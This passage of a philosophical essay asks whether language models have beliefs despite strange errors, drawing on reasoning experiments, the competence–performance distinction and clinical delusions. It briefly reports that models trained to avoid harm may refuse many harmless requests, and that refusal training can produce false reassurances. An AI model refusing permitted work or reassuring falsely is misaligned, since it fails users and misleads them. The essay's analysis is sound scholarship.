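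Training, like natural selection, doesn't seem to provide such a guarantee. Pre-training doesn't reward truth as such, and post-training rewards the answers that human raters prefer, which may be false when the raters can't check them. Post-training can also produce something like the rats' aversion. If developers penalise one harmful answer fifty times as heavily as one needless refusal, a model will do best by refusing many harmless requests, as if it believed they were dangerous.

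Reasoning training is the most promising case because it rewards correct answers directly, which makes the premise about truth nearly right by design. But the training needs problems whose answers someone can check, and a method that works on those may be unreliable, like the toad's, when a user asks about a tenancy dispute. Training can also reward correct answers that the model reached by bad reasoning. Unlike evolution, developers can choose what to reward and then test the result. Such tests can give good evidence that a particular model reasons well about particular subjects, but they don't justify assuming in advance that any trained system is rational.

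### Degrees of charity

Philosophers call the policy of avoiding interpretations that make people irrational the principle of charity. Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of it, which they apply to translating what people say, explaining their inferences and explaining their choices:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour the interpretation that they are irrational over others.
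3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead of following the norm.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

They reject the two strongest versions, partly because these lead to bad translations. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He was deliberately challenging the principle that contradictions cannot be true, so a translator who refused to let him contradict himself would get him wrong. When we understand most of what someone says, we have good reason to take an occasional contradiction at face value.

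Strong versions of the principle of charity also lead to bad psychology. Anyone who holds that people reason validly has to explain each regular mistake by some interference. As the mistakes accumulate, it becomes simpler to suppose that people are using a different method. Strong charity would also make it impossible to criticise people's reasoning and so to improve it. Thagard and Nisbett count reasoning as rational if it follows the best rules available, and these have improved greatly since the seventeenth century.

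They find the first two versions too weak to help, and keep the third. The third differs from the fourth in what it requires, as well as in how much. A thousand recorded contradictions might be overwhelming evidence that a chatbot is irrational, but they would not explain what it is doing. An account of how it produces its answers, tested on new questions, could justify calling it irrational with far fewer examples.

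However, an account of a model's mistakes could support either side of the dispute about whether models have beliefs. When psychologists say that people judge probabilities by resemblance, they are still describing how people get from some beliefs to others. If the best account of a model's mistakes also describes it as using information it has to reach conclusions, the model is an irrational believer. If facts about which words tend to occur together are enough to explain its mistakes, and explain its successes equally well, we have less need to attribute beliefs to it.

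### The continuity argument

On the views so far, some degree or kind of irrationality would rule out belief. Smithies and colleagues disagree. They accept that believers ought to hold their beliefs rationally, but deny that the concept of belief requires any minimum degree of rationality. They do not think experimental or clinical evidence can settle the matter, because all of it is consistent with a low enough minimum. They instead argue in stages, from real cases of irrationality to imaginary ones.

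The real cases are people with Capgras delusion, who say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Some are upset by the supposed impostor or hostile towards them, but others live with the person contentedly and show no concern for the one who is missing. Smithies and colleagues think that all of these patients believe what they say, since they say it with apparent sincerity and conviction. The patients share a disposition to feel convinced that the claim is true, which Smithies and colleagues take to be enough for belief.

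Smithies and colleagues next consider an imaginary condition, super-Capgras delusion. The patient still feels completely convinced that his wife is an impostor whenever he considers the question, but the conviction isn't based on evidence and plays no sensible part in his reasoning, actions or even speech. According to Smithies and colleagues, he still believes that she is an impostor. They compare him to Lewis's madman, who feels pain as we do although his pain has entirely different causes and effects, and suggest that if we can imagine pain without its usual role, we can imagine conviction without its usual role too.

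In the last stage, the condition spreads to all of the patient's beliefs, and then to every member of his species. The extreme case is a solitary Martian whose convictions feel just like ours but play none of the usual roles. Lewis would not have gone this far. He accepted that a madman could have beliefs, but only because the madman's inner states are of a type that plays the normal role in most of his kind. On that view, whether someone is in pain, or believes himself a fool, depends partly on the inner states of others. Smithies and colleagues object that this denies a mind to a lone Martian who feels exactly as we do.

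The argument doesn't succeed on continuity alone. A man can go bald one hair at a time, although no single hair makes the difference, and belief could likewise fade as its functions disappear. Smithies and colleagues say it would be arbitrary to set a minimum just low enough to include every real patient but high enough to exclude the imaginary ones, but a defender of a vague minimum doesn't have to draw such a precise line. The argument therefore depends on the claim that feeling convinced is enough for belief.

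Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who treats belief as a cluster of dispositions, denies this. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely affirms that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. He thinks there is no definite answer to whether she believes what she says. Smithies and colleagues reply that her belief is the obvious explanation of why she keeps saying it, and that she also has conflicting beliefs. This is a good reply about Juliet, but it doesn't apply to super-Capgras delusion, where the conviction no longer explains anything the patient says.

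It is also unclear what makes the patient's feeling a conviction about his wife rather than a conviction that it is Thursday, if his words and actions don't fit one better than the other. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the two convictions would feel different, and that connections with the outside world might help fix what each is about, but they leave the theory for later work. Anyone who thinks that a belief's use partly determines what it is about will doubt that they have described a belief.

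They also answer Cherniak's argument that belief attributions would predict nothing without a rationality requirement. We can predict irrational behaviour if it is systematic, as when we expect someone to blush because he is embarrassed, although blushing isn't a rational response to anything. And even if a claim about someone's beliefs predicted nothing, it could still make sense, just as we understand rival theories of the origin of the universe that current evidence can't decide between. This defeats the claim that such beliefs are inconceivable, but it doesn't help us find out whether a particular system has them.

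That is a serious limitation when the system is a machine. We take people's sincere assertions as signs of conviction because we know from our own experience that conviction leads to such assertions. Language models learned to write from these assertions, so a model could produce "I'm quite sure" where it fits whether or not it felt anything. Researchers can measure the probability a model gives to an answer, but nobody has shown that a high probability comes with a feeling.

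On this account, a model's errors are almost no evidence about whether it has beliefs. A model that feels conviction can make any number of errors, however strange, and still have beliefs. Perfect consistency would not produce conviction in a model that feels nothing. But the argument requires only that conviction be sufficient for belief, so a system without it might still have beliefs.

### How belief differs from imagination

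In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that neither sincere assertion nor a feeling of truth is enough for belief. Defining a sincere assertion as one that expresses a belief would be circular. If it is defined as one that expresses what feels true, speakers may be wrong about their own state of mind, since a strong feeling can lead people to accept a claim, and act on it in some contexts, without believing it. She acknowledges that ordinary usage conflicts with her view. In a study across several cultures and languages, participants credited people with believing what they sincerely asserted, even when their behaviour didn't fit. But she wants a psychological theory that distinguishes belief from states such as imagination and acceptance, and she doesn't think it has to match the everyday word exactly.

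She asks how a belief completely insulated from evidence, action and other beliefs would differ from something merely imagined. A child pretending to be an elephant acts on what he imagines and draws conclusions from it within the game. She answers that beliefs may be irrational, but when we notice that they are incoherent, we feel discomfort and try to restore coherence. When Lewis noticed that his ideas about Nassau Street and the railway couldn't all be true, he couldn't leave them as they were. By contrast, there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is an elephant in the morning and a pirate in the afternoon.

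The repair doesn't have to make anyone more rational overall. Some people respond to contrary evidence by dismissing it and becoming more confident, and children whom an experimenter forbids to play with a toy come to value it less. Both count as belief-like on her view because they reduce a felt conflict. Her example of a state that fails the test is Andrew's superstition. He seems persuaded that people who don't look each other in the eye during a toast will have seven years of bad sex. He knows that this is false, and it doesn't bother him that he goes on thinking it, so she concludes that he doesn't believe it.

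Smithies and colleagues are analysing the ordinary concept of belief, while Bergamaschi Ganapini is sorting mental states by what they do, so both could be right. Her kind of theory is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, because it has a testable implication. A researcher could show a chatbot two of its own conflicting answers and see what it does. An apology would be weak evidence, because training can reward the apology itself. If the chatbot gave up one of the answers and, without a reminder, revised others that depended on it, that would be better evidence. Bergamaschi Ganapini says that people feel distress when they fail to restore coherence, and nobody knows how to check for distress in a machine. But she also says that the repair can happen automatically and without conscious awareness, so we could look for the repair alone.

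On this view, a strange error counts against belief only if the system detects the conflict and does nothing about it. But Bergamaschi Ganapini quotes Tim Bayne's point that all our beliefs should be consistent with each other, whereas what we imagine needs to be consistent only within a single episode. A chatbot that corrects itself within each conversation but gives opposite answers in different ones looks more like someone telling several stories than someone with beliefs. This objection is much weaker if, as Beckmann and Butlin suggest, the believer is the model in a single conversation.

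### Insight or parochialism

Inhuman errors matter most on the similarity account. On this account, a model that makes mistakes we can't imagine making isn't like us in the way that attributing beliefs requires. This may be an insight about belief or just a prejudice in favour of minds like ours.

There is some insight in this view. We often predict what people will do by imagining ourselves in their place, and this method may fail when a system makes an error we can't imagine making. Such errors can also make it unclear what the system believes. Suppose a booking program says that a ferry sank on Tuesday, then sells tickets for the same ferry on Wednesday. We can't easily use our own beliefs to describe what the program believes, because none of us could believe that a ferry had sunk and still treat it as available. The program may have a belief that we would describe differently, or it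 may have produced the sentence without believing anything.

But what we can imagine depends on us as much as on the system. Someone who has read a lot of psychiatry can imagine mistakes that would baffle other people, but whether a patient has beliefs doesn't depend on what his doctor has read. Similarity to us also seems to be the wrong test when a creature reasons better than we do. A Martian who instantly noticed every inconsistency among a thousand beliefs would be very unlike us, but few people would conclude that he had no beliefs. Levin (1988), in *Must Reasons be Rational?*, denies that beliefs and desires must lead to behaviour by rational principles, or even by principles similar to our own. She argues that much weaker conditions are enough to explain behaviour.

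Stich's later work makes the standard look even more local. Stich (1991), summarising two chapters of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, treats beliefs as brain states that we link to claims about the world through an intuitive scheme. We take the belief that Thales drank water to be about H<sub>2</sub>O, but a different scheme could link it to the claim that he drank either H<sub>2</sub>O or some other liquid. Stich thinks we have our scheme largely through cultural and historical accident. He uses this to argue that there is nothing especially valuable about having true beliefs, but it is also a problem for the similarity account, because when a machine's states don't fit our scheme, the scheme may be part of the reason.

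It is also unclear who counts as "we" in the similarity account. A review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions research by Nisbett and others suggesting that styles of reasoning vary between cultures. People who reason in one style, for example, explain what an object does by its category and ignore its surroundings. If cultures differ in this way, people in one culture could easily imagine making an error that baffles people in another, and the similarity account would give different answers about the same machine depending on which culture was the standard.

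It is more reasonable to treat an inhuman error as a reason to distrust our usual predictions about a system than as proof that it has no beliefs. We can then study its errors and see whether attributing beliefs to it, with allowance for those errors, predicts what it does next. In his 1983 chapter, Stich analyzed the everyday concept of belief and left open whether anything in the world fits it. His account may correctly describe when people stop being comfortable with the word "believes" without settling what a machine is like.

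On this account, whether a machine counts as having beliefs also depends on facts about people. If experiments showed that people often make a mistake once thought peculiar to language models, the mistake would no longer count against attributing beliefs to the models, even though the models had not changed.

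## Experiments on human reasoning, and the difference between a slip and a faulty rule

Psychologists have recorded some mistakes in human reasoning that look as strange as a chatbot's, but they still described their subjects as having beliefs. Their reasons are relevant to what we can conclude from a language model's errors.

### Three experiments

Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. In the version Stich describes, subjects see four cards, each with one half masked. Card (a) shows a circle on the left, (b) a left half with no circle, (c) a circle on the right, and (d) a right half with no circle. Subjects must say which hidden halves they need to see to find out whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is (a) and (d), because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule. In one group of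 128 university students, five got it right. The most common wrong answers were (a) with (c), and (a) alone.

Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird sometimes then unmasked cards (a) and (d), showing a circle under each. Many subjects agreed that card (d) made the rule false but still insisted that they had only needed to see card (a). Nautilus quotes one subject who told Wason "I feel very unhappy about my original choice" but would make the same choice again.

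In 1972 Johnson-Laird, with Paolo and Maria Legrenzi, gave British subjects a version of Wason's card task that used envelopes and the rule that a sealed envelope must have a 5d stamp on it. The logic is the same as in Wason's task, but 22 of 24 subjects got the right answer.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied judgements of probability by describing a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean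 a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read it that way. Eighty-two per cent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested what happens to a belief when the evidence for it is discredited. Their subjects, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were told how well they were doing. The experimenters had decided this feedback in advance, and afterwards they told the subjects so. In the version Stich describes, they also showed each subject the instruction sheet that had assigned her to succeed, fail or do about average. Subjects told they had succeeded still rated their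 ability well above the average group's, and those told they had failed rated theirs below it. The effect mostly went away when the experimenters also explained how such impressions can persist without evidence.

### Why the subjects still counted as believers

On Dennett's early view, people who reason this badly would have no beliefs. Philosophers who wanted to defend human rationality concluded that the experiments were flawed or that the psychologists had misread them, not that 123 of the 128 students had no beliefs.

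One reason is that the findings are about beliefs. Ross and colleagues found that someone's belief about her own ability can outlast the evidence for it. They could not have found this if their subjects had no beliefs.

Attributing beliefs also helped to predict the mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. They asked a separate group of 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical feminist, the typical bank teller and so on, and 85 per cent ranked the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. The average rankings for resemblance and probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. So anyone who knew what the students believed about Linda, and that they judged probability by resemblance, could have predicted their wrong answers.

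The experiments also presupposed that the subjects had many ordinary beliefs. The subjects remembered the question while they worked on it and ticked the box next to the answer they preferred. An observer who decided that they had no beliefs would have needed another explanation for this.

Heil (1985), in *Rationality and Psychological Explanation*, tried to reconcile these results with the rationality constraint. He held that norms of rationality limit which beliefs we can ascribe to people but imply nothing about the mechanisms in their heads. On that view, Wason's students could be rational enough to have beliefs and still choose cards by a logically unsound method.

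### Competence and performance

The psychologists and philosophers argued instead over whether the subjects had used a bad method or used a good one badly. They borrowed the distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky had drawn for language in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and performance as what the system does when it uses them. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", and most have to read "the key that the man that the dog bit lost was brass" twice. They know the past tense of "swim" and how relative clauses work, but their attention lapses and their working memory fills up. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

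Suppose an accountant has an invoice for £120, including 20 per cent tax, and wants the price before tax, which is £100. If she knows the method but types a wrong digit, she has slipped. If she thinks the way to remove the tax is to take 20 per cent off the total, she will get £96, and she will make the same mistake on every invoice, even when she is rested and has a good calculator. The difference matters for predicting what she will do with the next invoice, but in both cases we can still say she believes this one is for £120.

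### Cohen's argument that the rules cannot be faulty

L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* that no experiment could show that ordinary people have faulty rules of reasoning. He held that we find out which rules are good by collecting people's immediate, untutored judgements about particular cases, for example that one claim follows from another or is likelier than another. We then look for the simplest principles that agree with most of these judgements, and accept a few exceptions, as physicists do with the ideal gas laws.

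According to Cohen, a psychologist who wants to describe the rules people actually have must start from the same judgements as someone working out how people ought to reason, and must look for the simplest principles in the same way. He concluded that the two inquiries must reach the same result, so the rules people have are the rules they ought to have. If psychologists found people reasoning by some other rule, that would only be a reason to revise our idea of good reasoning. Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes, but he had to attribute them all to poor attention, limited memory and other such obstacles.

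Stich replies that people may not all have the same rules. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and he sees no reason why competence in reasoning should vary less. He finds in Cohen only a brief suggestion that this competence may be innate. If it does vary, Cohen's method produces a different standard of good reasoning for each variety. If everyone's own rules were right for them, someone with a stupid rule would be reasoning well whenever he followed it. If the majority's rules were right for everyone, it would probably be right to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because most people probably do ignore it. We think they are wrong to. Stich and Nisbett instead proposed judging reasoning by the principles that experts accept on reflection, as we would judge an amateur's physics.

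In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Edward Stein argues that an inquiry into how people ought to reason and one into how they do reason can start from the same judgements and reach different results. In deciding how people ought to reason, we also use probability theory and philosophical argument, and may reject a popular judgement because of them. Psychologists describing how people do reason can't correct their data in this way.

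Cohen could answer Stich by saying that everyone has the same rules and some people apply them better than others. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people's scores on quite different reasoning problems tended to go together, and that on many of the problems people who did better on general ability tests gave the textbook answer more often. Chance lapses can't be the whole explanation, because then someone who failed one problem would be no more likely than anyone else to fail the next. A poor memory, though, would also hold someone back on every problem. Stanovich and West also found that among people of similar ability, those more willing to consider evidence against their own opinions did better, which is harder to explain by poor memory.

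Cohen's side has lost this argument among psychologists. Smithies and colleagues can't think of any current research programme on reasoning that assumes human competence exactly matches logic and probability theory. They add that even the pessimists think people reason well in a fairly wide range of cases. People therefore have beliefs even though they follow some faulty rules, so someone who thinks a language model has beliefs doesn't need to show that all its errors are slips.

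### Signs that an error is a slip

An error is more likely to be a slip if it becomes rarer when people have more time, a pencil or a clearer question. The conjunction fallacy behaves this way for some people. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses to rate the two statements separately, only 36 per cent made the mistake. But when 32 doctoral students in decision science had to rank eight statements that included these two, 85 per cent made it. The doctoral students had studied probability for years, so they presumably knew the rule and didn't notice that it applied. Among the untrained students, however, 57 per cent rated the feminist bank teller as more likely even when the alternative said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement.

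This sign fails when the help replaces the reasoning that the person was supposed to do. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* explains that Britain charged less to post an unsealed envelope. The subjects could have remembered which letters would break the rule without reasoning about "if". In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that students in Florida, which had no such rule, did no better with envelopes than with abstract symbols, but did much better with a rule about the legal drinking age. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby propose instead that people evolved a special ability to spot cheats. On either explanation, 22 right answers out of 24 don't show that the subjects had a general grasp of conditionals that the card task had failed to reveal.

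Another sign of a slip is that people take the mistake back when they think about it. Cherniak's Smith, if he had survived, would have seen at once what was wrong with lighting a match over the petrol tank. Many of Wason's subjects wouldn't give up their choice even with the refuting card in front of them. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument for each answer about Linda, 65 per cent preferred the one that appealed to resemblance. In both experiments, these subjects seem to be following a faulty rule. But people also take back a mistake out of politeness to the experimenter, or because they learned the right rule during the conversation, and they defend slips out of pride. One subject accepted the rule about conjunctions in an interview, and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

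Slips should also vary at random, whereas a faulty rule should repeatedly produce the same wrong answer. If the 128 students had tossed a coin for each card, about one in sixteen, or eight students, would have been right. Five were, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The errors also followed a pattern. In figures that Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, 46 per cent of people chose the equivalent of (a) and (c), and 33 per cent chose (a) alone.

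But a fixed limit can cause regular errors too. Nearly everyone makes a mistake at the same place in the sentence about the key, even though they all know English. And someone who applies a faulty rule carelessly will make errors that look random. Averages across people are even harder to interpret. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of abstract visual puzzles, warns that its average scores depend on how much the participants earned, how much time they had and who they were. It suggests that competence, meaning whether any human could solve the puzzle, would be a more durable measure. That measure makes sense for a species, but one person's success doesn't show that another person who failed had the ability.

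### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone argues that researchers should make the same allowances for machines as psychologists do for infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show where an object floats in the air, so their clumsiness hides what they know. Allowances can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one called Nim Chimpsky among people who used sign language. He learned some words and short phrases, but no grammar.

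Firestone mostly has in mind networks that label pictures. One such network, which could only choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently labelled a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. That seems like an error no person would make, but when Firestone and a colleague had people choose under the same restriction, people's choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. Another team altered photographs to fool networks fitted with a model of the human retina, and the alterations also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.

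One failure remained after these allowances. Researchers trained nine networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks readily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but they did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Both networks and people chose between two answers, and poor visual acuity could not explain the difference. Firestone treats this as a real difference in competence.

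Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. To avoid assuming that models know things, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They say researchers usually apply the distinction to a model's successes and rarely to its failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar double standard, in which people's mistakes don't count against their competence but a model has to be nearly perfect to be credited with any. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of judging other creatures by an inflated picture of ourselves "anthropofabulation". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both this habit and the opposite mistake of reading human traits into a model's output too easily.

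### What counts as a performance limit for a model

The clearest example comes from limiting how much computation a model can do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The extra rounds gave it no information about lamps, so the early answer was a performance error. A product that stopped early would still have given users that answer, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to take the limit into account.

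The format of a test can also limit how well a model performs. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models follow the rules of grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, and separately by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to each sentence. Models often did better on the second test, because a model can give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" and still be bad at answering questions about grammar. Andrew Lampinen looked at a study in which people had beaten models on sentences with clauses inside clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

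A few examples might teach a model the skill as well as the format. One check is to use examples with the same layout from a different subject. If the model still improves, it needed the layout. If it improves only with examples of the skill itself, it may have learned something from them.

Failures are harder to interpret when a test needs two abilities and the model has only one. Some models that solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABD, so what does MNO become?" do much worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without a program to help them. Millière and Rathkopf think counting could explain the gap. They treat a demand such as counting as separate from the ability under test if the failure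 comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This is a good principle, but applying it usually requires looking inside the model. Without that evidence, a defender could blame each failure on another missing skill until "analogical reasoning" meant only whatever the model could already do.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, raises a different problem. If a test asks for a lethal dose and the model declines to answer, the grader may count that as an error, although declining doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Similarly, in Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of the mirror test, an animal that recognises itself may leave a mark on its face because it doesn't mind the mark. Researchers could train the model further so that it stops refusing, using text that contains none of the answers being tested. If the answers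 then appear, they were already in the weights. This is harder when training has taught a model to give a false reassurance instead of a refusal, because the reassurance looks like any other statement.

One mechanism in a model can also interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning to add numbers and give the remainder after division. It developed a general method while it still held memorised answers, and those answers lowered its scores on new problems until later training removed them. The network was therefore competent before its scores improved, but because both mechanisms belonged to it, another observer could call the mixture a faulty rule. The same problem arises when someone knows probability theory but still judges Linda by resemblance.

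### When the plea of mere performance cannot be tested

Cohen's argument implies that no evidence could show people's rules of reasoning to be faulty, and defenders of language models can end up making the same kind of claim when they appeal to performance "under ideal conditions". If a model's ideal conditions are whichever ones it succeeds in, then once it has succeeded at a task, even by luck, no number of failures could show that it lacks the ability.

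Stich mentions a better approach from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. We can credit a creature with an internal logic that it doesn't always follow if that logic, together with independent theories of whatever else affects its behaviour, best explains what it does. As with feasible inferences, we can't make up these theories to fit the errors. Stich adds that the same evidence could show that the internal logic is bad.

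Suppose an independent theory predicts that a model slips on one step in twenty, whatever the problem, and never recovers. The model should then solve about 90 per cent of two-step problems, 60 per cent of ten-step problems and 36 per cent of twenty-step problems. If it instead fails half of the two-step problems that contain the word "unless" and almost none of the others, these slips don't explain the failures, and a faulty rule about "unless" becomes more likely.

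Random variation in a language model's answers is a poor guide to whether an error is a slip or a faulty rule, because sampling makes answers vary whatever the cause. It helps to look at which answer is most common. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 30 out of 100 independent runs, the majority of eleven runs will be wrong only about 8 per cent of the time. If it gets the question wrong in 70 out of 100, the majority will be wrong about 92 per cent of the time. Errors that a majority vote removes may well be slips, while errors that become more frequent under a vote have a steadier cause, which could be a faulty rule or a fixed limit such as too little space to work through the problem.

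Testing whether a hidden obstacle caused a model's error often depends on having enough access to the model. Researchers outside the company that made it may be unable to see its output probabilities, change how much it reasons before answering or train away its refusals. They can still suggest that an obstacle might have caused the error, but that gives them no reason to think that the model has the ability it failed to show.

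## Clinical reports of delusion

Wason's students chose the wrong cards, but nobody doubted that they had beliefs. Philosophers do disagree about whether psychiatric patients believe what they say when they claim that they are dead or that an impostor has replaced their wife. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

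The previous edition also required a delusion to be false. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay object in *Delusional Belief* that a man can be certain for no good reason that his wife is unfaithful, and happen to be right. Clinicians instead consider how implausible the claim is in context, and whether the person holds it with unwarranted certainty and despite argument. Even that certainty comes and goes in many patients.

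Some people have delusions about many unrelated things. The mathematician John Nash said he would become Emperor of Antarctica and that he was the left foot of God. Philosophers have argued mostly about monothematic delusions, which concern a single topic in someone whose thinking may otherwise seem normal.

### What patients have said and done

The claim about an impostor is the Capgras delusion. Patients with Cotard delusion say that they are dead, or that parts of their body no longer exist. *Cotard's Syndrome in a Patient with Schizophrenia* summarises a case that the French neurologist Jules Cotard described in 1880. A woman of 43 said that she had no brain, nerves or stomach, and concluded that she did not need to eat.

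Young, Robertson and colleagues (1992), in *Cotard delusion after brain injury*, reported on a young man who became convinced that he was dead. He also had trouble recognising familiar faces and buildings, and his surroundings felt unreal. Smithies and colleagues recount that when his mother took him to South Africa, he concluded that he must be in hell, because it was hot and he was dead. He explained her presence by saying that he had borrowed her spirit to show him around, and that she was really asleep in Scotland.

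Given the premise that he was dead, the man reasoned quite well. He combined it with something he could feel and something he had been taught about hell, and he noticed that his mother's company needed explaining. But drawing conclusions from a premise is not enough to show belief in it, because a child pretending to be an elephant also draws conclusions. Unlike the child, who stops when the game ends, this man used the idea to interpret a journey to another continent.

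The psychologist Katharine Leafhead interviewed several Cotard patients at length for *Delusions and attentional bias* (1997). One of them, a 61-year-old man she calls RB, kept looking at the clock on the ward. He thought it should have stopped when he died, and he became very distressed because he could not understand why it hadn't.

Another patient, a woman of 29 called JK, agreed that she could feel her heart beating, feel heat and cold, and tell when her bladder was full. Leafhead suggested that these sensations were evidence that she was alive. JK replied that they could not be, since she had them and was dead. When Leafhead asked whether she, Leafhead, would feel her heart beat if she were dead, JK very reluctantly agreed that it might be possible. In a later conversation JK agreed readily, saying that it must be possible because it had happened to her.

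JK's argument is valid. If she was dead and could feel her heart beat, then the dead can feel their hearts beat. Most people would reject the premise that she was dead, but she kept it and gave up a belief about death that almost everyone else holds. She was very upset after the first of these conversations and had a minor relapse. On Bergamaschi Ganapini's theory, her distress and her attempt to resolve the conflict are signs of a belief.

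JK also worried that she would get into trouble for claiming social security benefits while dead, and no reassurance helped. This fear makes sense only if she combined the delusion with ordinary beliefs about who is entitled to benefits. But at the height of the delusion she tried to harm herself, which fits less well with believing she was already dead.

### Two-factor theories

To explain a monothematic delusion, Coltheart and colleagues ask what brought the idea to the patient's mind and, separately, why he accepted it despite so much evidence against it. Theories that give each question its own answer are called two-factor theories.

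The usual explanation of how the Capgras delusion arises was proposed by Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young in 1990. They suggested that the patient recognises his wife's face normally but no longer has the emotional response that goes with it, so she looks right but feels like a stranger. A similar loss of familiarity may contribute to the Cotard delusion. Leafhead describes a suggestion by Young and his colleagues that mood then affects which explanation the patient reaches. Depressed people tend to look for the causes of bad events in themselves, so a depressed patient may conclude that he has died, while a suspicious one may conclude that other people have changed. *Sequential Cotard and Capgras delusions* (Wright, Young and Hellawell, 1993) describes a patient, KH, who had the Cotard delusion while depressed and the Capgras delusion while feeling persecuted. The theory predicts this pattern,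 though one patient cannot establish the theory.

The strange experience cannot be the whole cause. Smithies and colleagues cite a 1995 study of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. These people also have a weakened emotional response to familiar faces they recognise, but they don't have Capgras delusion. Something else must stop Capgras patients from rejecting the idea of an impostor. It might be a bias towards explanations that fit what they observe over ones that fit what they already know, or a fault in their ability to evaluate beliefs. Researchers have not agreed on which.

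Theorists also disagree about whether the patient's conscious experience helps to form the Capgras delusion. On some recent accounts, the brain reaches the impostor explanation unconsciously, and the finished belief is the first thing the patient is aware of. Garry Young argues in *Amending the revisionist model of the Capgras delusion* (2014) that conscious experience does contribute.

Most two-factor theorists assume that delusions are beliefs. Someone who denies this could accept both factors but describe the second as a failure to notice that an idea is only imaginary. So explaining how a delusion arises doesn't by itself settle whether the patient believes it.

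### An inconsistent triad

Smithies and colleagues set out the philosophical problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Delusions are beliefs.
- If delusions are beliefs, they violate even minimal standards of rationality.
- All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft (2002) deny that delusions are beliefs. On their view, the patient imagines something and mistakes the imagining for a belief, so a man who says he is Napoleon is only imagining that he is. This explains why evidence doesn't move him, since people don't give up a daydream on learning that it is false. The account is much less convincing for JK, because people don't usually feel lasting guilt about benefits they have only imagined claiming improperly.

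The psychiatrist German Berrios went further in 1991 and held that delusions are empty speech acts that only look like statements of belief. Critics say much the same about chatbots. Leafhead replies to Berrios that "belief" may be the wrong word for fleeting, poorly formed delusions but seems right for stable, elaborate ones. She also thinks the severity of some patients' behaviour is hard to explain unless they take their delusions to be true.

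Brendan Maher (1974) instead denied that delusions are so irrational, because he thought that patients reason normally about very abnormal experiences. Smithies and colleagues object that an impostor is a terrible explanation of why a wife seems unfamiliar. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illness affecting the husband's feelings is initially 10,000 times as likely as his wife having been secretly abducted and replaced by a perfect double. Even if his experience would be ten times as probable given the replacement as given the illness, the illness is still 1,000 times as likely. A patient who has never heard of such an illness could still think that something is wrong with him.

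Maher's defenders could say that the patient makes no inference and simply trusts an experience of seeing an impostor, as we trust our eyes. Smithies and colleagues doubt that vision can represent who someone is, as opposed to what they look like. They add that the proposal wouldn't explain the patient's further belief that someone abducted his wife, or why he still trusts the experience after hearing the evidence against it.

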